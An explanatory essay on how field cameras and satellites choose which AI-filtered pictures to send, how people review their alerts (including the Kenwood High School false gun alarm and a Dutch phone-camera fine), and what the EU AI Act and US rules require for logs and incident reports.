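Expiry lets the camera catch up after an outage. After five days offline, it has 1,000 selected pictures waiting, but its connection can carry only the 200 selected each new day. Cancelling the 500 overdue offloading requests loses little, because rangers can't act on a five-day-old elephant sighting. The 300 audit pictures are still useful, and the camera can clear them in eight days if it uses the 40 daily places reserved for training examples.

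In *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated a queue in which pictures never expired. Their satellite took a picture every two seconds and could transmit at 30 megabits a second for three seconds in each minute. That left 3 megabits for each picture, which was not enough, so later pictures waited longer and longer. Such queues form easily because a satellite in low orbit may have only about 5 minutes of contact in each 95-minute orbit. Sending the newest pictures first would deliver some of them promptly, but the oldest might never be sent.

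Default settings can delete the wrong data. By default, a data stream in AWS's edge software can hold 256 MB, or about 13 days of the example camera's selected pictures, and its contents never expire. A separate cache for short messages holds 2.5 MB and discards the oldest first when full, according to an answer in the forum thread *greengrass ipc to iot core in low no connectivity regions*. It could hold two weeks of the camera's alerts, summaries and log entries. In a longer outage, it would first discard the records from the days when the trouble began, which an engineer would most want to see.

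Deleting the oldest audit pictures would remove a whole period from the error estimate. Deleting pictures at random does less harm. If the camera deletes a random half of the waiting audit pictures and records the deletion, each remaining picture counts twice and the estimate is still right on average, though less precise.

The record of the outage should give its start and end, its cause if known, and the number of pictures taken, deleted and never taken. The last number is easy to overlook. Fang and colleagues measure delay by the average age of the clips waiting for upload, which leaves out anything that happened while the system was switched off. A camera that missed five days of salmon because it was off could still show almost no delay by this measure.

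### Keeping the pictures and asking for them later

Storage is much cheaper than transmission. The example camera produces 1 GB of compressed pictures a day, so a 128 GB memory card would hold about four months of them. The operator can then ask new questions about an event after it has happened, which is impossible if the camera deletes whatever it does not send.

*Video Analytics with Zero-streaming Cameras* (2019) describes cameras that record everything to cheap local storage and upload nothing until somebody asks, for example after a theft from a warehouse. Streaming the same video live would take 1 to 2 megabits a second per camera. The design suits investigations, but it can't warn anyone while a theft is happening.

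Operators need to be selective about what they request over a slow link. Suppose a farmer reports trampled maize, and the operator wants to see what passed the example camera between 10 pm and 4 am five nights earlier. The camera took about 2,500 pictures in that time, and sending them all would occupy the connection for 12 days. The operator could instead request every tenth picture as a 5 KB thumbnail, which would total 1.25 MB, and then 20 full pictures from the minutes that look interesting, which would add 2 MB. The thumbnails would probably show an elephant but not a leopard.

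The request is only a few bytes, which matters when the link to the device is slower than the link from it. *Revisiting-Aware In-Orbit Edge Computing for Earth Observation* (Sun, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that satellites typically receive commands at tens to hundreds of kilobits a second and send pictures down at hundreds of megabits a second or more.

An operator can also use stored pictures to check a filter's past decisions, by requesting a random sample of the pictures it rejected or running a better model over everything on the memory card. This is impossible if the camera is stolen with the card in it, and privacy law may not allow the operator to keep four months of pictures of passers-by.

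### How experts steer the salmon cameras

ATLAS, the system that Fang and colleagues ran at 18 rivers from April to November 2025, reserves a share of the connection for audits and ranks data in an order that experts can change. An expert writes a request in ordinary language, such as to find adult salmon moving upstream. A program turns this into a checklist of what to look for, what to exclude, whether to count or follow movement, when the request applies and which visual details matter.

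On the device, small vision models describe each clip in text. A language model then reads the descriptions with the checklist and notes about the site, and produces two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the probability that an expert would find the clip relevant, and the second is the model's estimate of its own error. The system ranks clips by

relevance × (1 − uncertainty)

A clip with a relevance of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.3 scores 0.63, just behind one with 0.7 and 0.05, which scores 0.665.

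A separate program, trained by trial and error on recorded weather and battery data, decides how many bytes to send and sets a minimum relevance. The device deletes ordinary clips below that minimum. It first uses a fixed fraction of the bytes to send the random and uncertain sentinel clips, and stores any it can't send yet. If the forecast shows the battery falling below its reserve, or the link failing, the device postpones the entire upload.

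ATLAS's ranking ignores clip size. Suppose 20 MB is available, one 20 MB clip scores 0.8, and four 5 MB clips score 0.5 each. ATLAS would send the large clip, for a total score of 0.8. Ranking by score per byte would send the four small clips, for a total of 2.0. The difference matters little if the clips are all about the same length.

Experts mark each uploaded clip as relevant or not and can add comments such as "debris drift". The system sends their corrections to the device at the river during the next upload, and these corrections change later scores without retraining.

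Two systems can't be tested with the same battery and weather conditions at one river, so Fang and colleagues compared ATLAS with its rivals by replaying recordings on the same hardware. Accuracy is the share of clips the system handled as an expert would have, sending the relevant ones and leaving out the rest. The best rival combined an object detector with its own trained upload program.

| Task | Motion trigger | Best rival | ATLAS |
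|---|---|---|---|
| One salmon species | 72.3% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| Other species and obstructions | 13.0% | 76.6% | 88.2% |
| Changes in salmon activity | 21.0% | 62.6% | 82.0% |
| Upstream movement only | 60.7% | 74.8% | 87.4% |

ATLAS ran at least 99.7% of the time in every task, compared with 75.9% to 96.5% for the best rival. Removing the energy planning cut average uptime from 99.8% to 91.6%. Average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 76.7% without the language model, and to 83.8% without the experts' updates. During a long rainy spell, ATLAS held clips back to save power, then sent them once the sun returned.

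The accuracy figures may not show how well ATLAS picks out relevant clips. If the motion trigger sent nearly every clip in the second task, its 13% accuracy suggests that only about 13% of the clips were relevant. A system that sent nothing would then score about 87%, just below ATLAS. The gap between ATLAS and such a system would also be small in the third task. The paper does not report recall, which would show how many of the relevant clips ATLAS delivered.

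Experts had judged every candidate clip, including those ATLAS would not have sent, so the evaluation could detect clips that ATLAS wrongly discarded. Neither the evaluation nor the sentinel clips could reveal a salmon that the motion detector had missed.

### Changing a satellite's filter from the ground

*DynaFilter* (Zhang, Liu and Mottola, 2026) describes a filter for satellites that the cloud can adjust whenever users want something different. The filter saves energy by examining pictures before fully decompressing them.

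A JPEG file divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores 64 numbers for each. One gives the block's average brightness and the other 63 describe its detail. The sum of the sizes of those 63 numbers measures the block's texture, which is low for calm water and high for the edge of an aeroplane. In Zhang and colleagues' example image, texture was 15 to 25 times as high around objects as in the background.

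When a user asks for a type of object, a small neural network in the cloud predicts suitable ranges of brightness and texture. It sends these to the satellite in a message of only a few bytes. The satellite selects the blocks within those ranges, joins neighbouring ones into regions and runs its detector only there. For video, it also uses the movement information already stored in the compressed file.

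In tests on two small computers with labelled satellite and drone pictures, the filter made detection 2.2 to 3 times as fast as analysing whole pictures and used up to 88.6% less energy. Accuracy stayed within 1.8% of full analysis on satellite pictures and 2.4% on drone pictures. The reported reduction in image data, up to 7.1 times, refers to what the device had to decompress, not what it sent. In the video test, the filter saved 92% of the bandwidth, and tracking scored 67.8%, compared with 68.5% when the cloud received everything.

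These tests could detect wrongly discarded objects because people had labelled the whole of each picture and an object in a skipped block lowered the score. But they covered only the 15 and 10 labelled types of object, and none took place in orbit. Tracking was weak for small objects, with a score of 43.2% for those under 32 pixels across when using only brightness and texture, although adding movement information raised it considerably.

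In use, the design reserves no share of the connection for skipped regions, so the cloud would receive only what passed the filter. Haze softens edges and so lowers texture, which could push real objects outside the chosen range. The operator would then receive fewer detections and might conclude that there were fewer ships. Sending a few randomly chosen skipped regions would guard against this and use little bandwidth.

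### Reordering pictures without deleting any

*EARTHSIGHT* (Erol, Lee and Mahajan, 2026) changes only the order in which satellites send their pictures and deletes none of them, so an ordinary mistake delays a picture instead of losing it.

Users submit conditions, such as a cloud-free picture that contains a ship, with a priority from 1 to 5. A ground station works out which conditions apply to each planned picture and estimates how much data the satellite can send at its next contact. To settle each picture's priority quickly, the satellite then runs small models, giving earlier places to those that are fast, accurate and likely to rule the picture out. Rejected pictures go into a middle tier, ahead of those that were low priority from the start, in case the models were wrong.

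Erol and colleagues timed the models on real chips and simulated the satellites. They measured the delay for each important picture from the satellite's first contact with the ground after taking it, which excludes the wait before that contact. In a city-monitoring test, 90% of these pictures arrived within 21 minutes, compared with 51 minutes for an earlier system. The gain was small in a natural-disaster test, where even the earlier system could process most pictures in time.

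They also varied the accuracy of the models while keeping their speed the same:

| Model accuracy | Important pictures sent at the first opportunity | Median delay | 95% arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 7 min | 34 min |
| 90% | 88% | 8 min | 66 min |
| 80% | 83% | 8 min | 76 min |
| 60% | 73% | 10 min | 90 min |

This evaluation could detect every wrong rejection because the simulation contained the correct priorities. Poor models barely changed the median delay but nearly tripled the longest delays. An operator who monitored only the median delay would hardly notice the difference between a perfect model and one that was wrong 40% of the time.

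Reordering the pictures depends on having enough capacity to send the low-priority ones eventually. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues with ten ground stations, satellites delivered only about 30% of the data they collected within a fixed period such as a day. Sending only the parts of each scene that had changed since an earlier pass raised this to 88%. If the connection is always too slow, the satellite eventually runs out of storage and has to delete the pictures at the end of the queue. The example camera can send 2% of its pictures, so reordering alone would leave the other 98% on the memory card.

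## Who reviews the decisions, and what records must be kept?

The example camera's 300 daily alerts take up only 0.02 MB of data, but at 20 seconds each, a ranger would spend 100 minutes a day reading them. Reading them prevents harm only if the ranger can recognise a mistake and still do something about it.

### What a reviewer needs

A text message that reads "elephant, 02:14" gives the ranger no way to judge whether the detection is right. A picture of a grey shape is better, and the pictures taken just before and after might show the shape walking. Omnilert, an American company whose software looks for guns in security-camera video, sends its reviewers a full image, a zoomed image and a short clip. Omnilert's *What is visual gun detection* explains that a single image often lacks the context for an informed decision.

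Reviewers also need enough time. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, Evolv scanners in 27 Baltimore City high schools process 14,000 entries each morning, and about 30% trigger an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts, or 156 per school. If each check took 15 seconds, each school would need about 39 minutes of staff time before lessons begin.

Finally, a reviewer needs the power to stop or reverse the action. At the Kenyan site where an elephant alert opens a water valve, a reviewer who sees the picture an hour later can correct the record, but the water has already been released. The operator could keep the valve shut until a person confirms the alert, but there may not be time to wait for confirmation when a polar bear is in a town. In urgent cases it is safer to begin with an action that does little harm if the alert is false, such as sounding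 a horn, and to require confirmation for anything more serious.

### False alarms when real events are rare

The number of false alarms a reviewer sees for each correct report depends heavily on how common the real event is:

(share of images without the event × false-alarm rate) / (share with the event × recall)

The example camera finds 71% of animals and reports an animal in 0.62% of empty images (60 of 9,663). Suppose the operator moves it to a site where only one image in 10,000 contains an animal, and both rates stay the same.

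| Per 10,000 images | Original site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Images with an animal | 337 | 1 |
| Correct reports | 240 | 0.7 |
| False alarms | 60 | 62 |
| False alarms per correct report | 0.25 | 87 |

The model is no worse than before, but almost 99% of its reports are now false. Even if an engineer cut the false-alarm rate by 90%, the ranger would still see about nine false alarms for each real animal.

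Weapons in schools are rarer still. Baltimore City's school system said its scanners detected no weapons in the previous school year. If every day of a 180-day year resembled the mornings described above, staff handled about 756,000 alerts without finding a weapon. That figure doesn't show how many weapons the scanners missed.

### Why people miss rare events

People become less attentive when little happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

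People also miss more targets in short tasks when the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only 1% did. At the example camera's new site, about 1% of the reports are real. If a ranger there missed 30% of the real animals in those reports, recall would fall from 71% for the camera alone to 50% for the camera and ranger together. This estimate is rough, because a real picture of a leopard may be easier to judge than a crowded laboratory display.

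Another problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave volunteers a simulated flying task. When a computer aid that was usually right failed to point out certain events, the volunteers using it noticed 59% of them, compared with 97% for volunteers without an aid. A ranger who trusts the example camera might likewise stop looking for elephants between alerts.

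Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 test scans. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly.

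An operator can reduce this effect by asking the reviewer for a judgement before showing the model's label and confidence. Adding pictures with known contents may help when real animals are rare. If the operator added seven known animal pictures a day to the new site's reports, about 11% of the pictures the ranger saw would show an animal instead of 1%, and the operator could measure how many of the planted pictures the ranger missed. The planted pictures must not set off a real response.

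### Why police came to Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a bag of crisps. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. *Omnilert Gun Detect* (Green, 2024) describes software that runs on ordinary computers on the customer's premises rather than in the cameras. These computers are designed to analyse video from 55 existing cameras. Green describes the product in general, so Kenwood's installation may have differed.

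The first person to check the alert got it wrong. Omnilert's own monitoring team saw "what appeared to be a firearm", according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County councilman calls for review of school gun-detection system*, and passed the alert on. The next reviewers got it right, but police still came. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

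| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issued the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police liaison reviewed it and cancelled it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived |

The police therefore arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation. Officers pointed guns at the student and handcuffed him.

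The cancellation had reached the principal's phone as a separate text message. The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found after AI tool said student had a gun* describes the findings of Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The principal opened the link in the alert, watched the video and enlarged the image. The investigators concluded that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation. The principal said she noticed it only after police had cleared the grounds.

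Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them from the police. The school system says that principals receive alerts only "for awareness purposes" and that its safety department decides whether to call the police. But the software did not prevent a principal from acting on an old alert by phone. The Inspector General also warned that the school system loses control of alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

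The report recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff and police twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format. Always showing an alert's current status first would address the cause more directly, because the principal would have seen "cancelled" before the video. The police dispatcher could check the same record before sending officers.

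Four students sued in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, their complaint alleges that the model was 90% confident, that the officials who cancelled the alert recognised the crisps, and that the principal sent a screenshot to the school's officer more than ten minutes later. No court has ruled on these claims. The students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, while the school system says she did not know about it. Omnilert apologised for what the students went through and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", in a statement quoted in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

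The lawyer also says the county has 12 false positives a day. Spread over the 9,500 cameras in the Inspector General's report, that would be one per camera roughly every two years, so even a low error rate per camera can give reviewers false alarms every day. According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the lawsuit cites the Inspector General's report to claim that over 99% of alerts were false positives. The Banner more carefully reports that fewer than 1% of alerts required calling the police, and some of the others could have been correct detections of a toy gun or a police officer's weapon.

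Human review can't help if the system sends no alert. In January 2025, an Omnilert system at Antioch High School in Nashville did not detect the handgun a student used to kill another student in the cafeteria, so reviewers had nothing to check. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a survivor has sued Omnilert and that its chief executive said the gun was not visible to the cameras.

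### The driver who scratched his head

In the Netherlands, human review failed to catch a mistake. In October 2023, a police camera system called MONOcam photographed Tim Hanssen driving with a hand beside his head. He says he was scratching his head, but he received a €380 fine for holding a phone, plus €9 in administrative fees, according to his account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures.

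A person had checked the photograph of Hanssen and confirmed the fine. According to a report republished by the AI Incident Database, he seems at first glance to be on the phone, but a closer look shows that his hand is empty. The reviewer therefore had the necessary evidence and still made the wrong decision. Automation bias may have contributed, but so may haste, and someone who had never seen the model's answer could have made the same mistake. In a translated blog post quoted in Boing Boing's *AI screw-up results in man being fined $400 for scratching his head* (2024), Hanssen, who develops image-analysis software, describes the error as an ordinary false positive.

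Police staff the MONOcam at the roadside, usually for a few hours at a time. Published accounts of the case do not establish whether its model ran inside the camera or on a computer beside it. The police publish a log for each session, and one of these, Politie's *Geleidelijst MonoCam* (2024), lets readers see the date, time and place of a check. Such a log can show whether the camera was on a particular road that day, but not what a driver was holding.

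A newer camera, the *focusflitser*, works unattended for longer periods. It selects suspicious photographs and sends them to the national fine-collection agency, where an enforcement officer decides whether there was an offence. The officer has an overview picture showing the number plate and a close-up of the driver, according to iCulture's *Boete voor telefoon vasthouden achter het stuur wordt weer duurder*. The vehicle's registered keeper can view a photograph online, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Deze flitser meet je snelheid niet* (2026).

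These cameras have made phone fines much more common. Recorded offences rose from 79,329 in May to August 2025 to 123,930 in the same months of 2026, and Hart van Nederland's *Fors meer verkeersboetes, mede door extra controles* (2026) attributes the whole increase to the new cameras. The cameras led to more than 73,000 fines in 2025. If officers had wrongly confirmed 1% of those, about 730 people would have been fined for something they did not do. Successful appeals would reveal only some of these mistakes, since many people pay a fine rather than contest it.

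### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops or commissions a system and sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. The following articles matter most for reviewing decisions and keeping records.

| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
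| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand, disregard, override and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people with authority to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life |
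| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. If a serious incident happens, the deployer must inform the provider immediately.

A 2026 amendment, known as the Omnibus, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act largely exempts systems put on the market before those dates until their design changes significantly, so a fleet of cameras could stay outside the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

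Many sensing systems are not high-risk at all.

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Camera that identifies people from a distance by their faces | Yes, where its use is legal |
| Safety component of road traffic management or of the water, gas, heating or electricity supply | Yes |
| Sensors that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour | Yes |
| Medical feature of a watch | Yes, if an outside body must assess it under device law |
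| Driving system of a car | Mostly left to separate vehicle law |
| Wildlife camera that only labels animals | No |
| School gun detector | Probably not |
| Roadside phone camera | Probably not |

The Act's entries on education cover admissions, assessment and cheating in tests, not weapon detection. A gun detector that does not identify people also falls outside the entries on biometrics. A camera that detects drivers using phones enforces traffic law, but it is probably not a safety component of the road network. Authorities or courts could read the entries more broadly. The Act also makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people.

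The Act has stricter rules for face identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. At Kenwood, Omnilert's monitoring team and the principal both thought the student might have a gun, while three other people had already rejected the alert. Requiring two confirmations would not have settled that disagreement, so an operator also needs to decide whose rejection is final.

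The log for such a system must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. These records are useful for investigating a false match but would not help anyone find a missed one, because the Act does not require the log to keep inputs that produced no match. Under Article 12, providers of other high-risk systems can decide exactly what to log, as long as the records help identify risks and monitor performance.

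### Reporting medical devices and automated cars in the United States

The United States has no single law like the EU's AI Act that covers all these systems. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, with or without AI, and NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, collects reports of crashes that involve automated driving. Their reporting rules compare with the EU's as follows.

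| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| FDA device reporting | A death or serious injury that a device may have caused, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days for manufacturers; 5 working days if the danger requires urgent action |
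| NHTSA's crash order, as amended in 2025 | Serious crashes in which the automation was active within the previous 30 seconds | 5 days |

All three depend on somebody noticing an event and connecting it with the system. If a watch misses a case of high blood pressure and the wearer has a stroke two years later, the manufacturer may never hear of it. Even if it does, the miss may not count as a malfunction. Apple's feature missed more than half of the cases in its trial, so a miss is part of its expected performance. FDA reports are therefore more useful for finding devices that break than for measuring how often working devices are wrong.

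The FDA can also examine how a manufacturer plans to change a model. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes future updates, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application each time. The agency's draft guidance from January 2025, which is not binding, also recommends that manufacturers describe how they will monitor performance after release.

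NHTSA's order covers driver-assistance systems as well as cars that drive themselves. It requires a report within five days if, for example, somebody dies, an airbag deploys or the car hits a pedestrian. Companies must also send monthly reports of less serious crashes of self-driving cars. They don't have to report near misses, although a near miss may reveal the same error as a crash.

The reports also don't include the distance each fleet has driven. A company with ten crashes in one million miles has ten times the crash rate of a company with ten crashes in ten million, but both would file ten reports. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data may also learn of more crashes than a rival that waits for customers to complain, and so appear less safe. The reports are useful for choosing crashes to investigate, but ranking companies would also require each fleet's mileage and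 some allowance for differences in how companies learn of crashes.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everyone's picture

The Dutch phone cameras show how protecting privacy can make errors harder to measure. According to Security.NL's *OM wil meer flitscamera's die vasthouden van telefoon detecteren*, the camera, called a focusflitser, photographs every passing driver but destroys the picture at once if it detects no device. This protects thousands of people who did nothing wrong, but it also deletes every picture in which the camera missed a phone. The operator can therefore estimate precision from the officers' decisions but can't estimate recall.

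The operator could keep a small random sample of the unflagged photographs for a few days, have two people label them separately, and then delete them. It would need to keep only the number of photographs checked, the number showing a phone, and each photograph's chance of selection. Two people should label the photographs because nobody could recheck the labels after deletion. Blurring the driver's face is a poor alternative, because it could also hide a phone held to the ear.

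Staged tests avoid the problem because no member of the public would appear in the pictures. Police staff could drive past the camera on a closed road, some with phones and some with a hand at the ear, and count how many of each the system flags. The tests should include rain, darkness and reflections on the windscreen.

Logs can usually be kept much longer than pictures. On the example camera, six months of log entries would take up about 29 MB, while the memory card has room for only about four months of pictures. It makes sense to keep the full log for six months, as the AI Act requires of high-risk systems, and each picture only while somebody might need it, for example until the deadline for appealing a fine has passed.

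A log that covers only the machine is incomplete, however long it is kept. In Baltimore County, officials could reconstruct the alert, the cancellation and the principal's call to the minute, but the Inspector General could not verify that staff had been trained because investigators received no attendance records. An operator should therefore also record who reviewed each alert, what they could see, what they decided and whether anyone later reversed the decision.

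### Who can check the operator's figures

Operators and vendors have reasons to present their systems favourably, and they often hold the only data. After the Kenwood incident, the superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", and Omnilert said it had worked as designed, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. They meant that it had sent a possible threat to people for review. That may be true, but neither statement addresses how many false alarms reviewers should have to handle or how many guns the software misses.

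An outsider needs legal access to answer such questions. Maryland's Inspector General had that access. Under the AI Act, authorities can require the provider of a high-risk system to hand over its logs. Consumer-protection agencies can also act, as the FTC did against Evolv. The students in Baltimore County may obtain records through their lawsuit. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that they want the court to stop the schools from using Omnilert until training and procedures improve.

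The outside reviewer should choose a random sample from all the decisions, including those that produced no alert, because an operator choosing the examples could pick the easy ones. The operator must also be unable to change the records afterwards.

A *cryptographic hash* can provide the second safeguard with little extra data. It is a short number calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different number. Each night, the example camera could hash every picture together with its label, then hash the results in pairs, repeating this until one 32-byte number remained. It would send that number to an independent auditor. The next day, the auditor would pick 30 pictures at random, and the operator would supply each one with its label and 14 other hashes, which take up 448 bytes. The auditor could then recalculate the 32-byte number to confirm that nobody had altered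 those pictures or their labels since the camera sent the number.

The 30 pictures would take 3 MB, which the camera's budget already sets aside for its daily check of "empty" decisions. But an operator who controlled the camera's software could alter pictures before the camera hashed them, and no hash can reveal an animal that passed while the camera was off. So the auditor should also inspect some cameras in person and stage a few events without telling the operator when.
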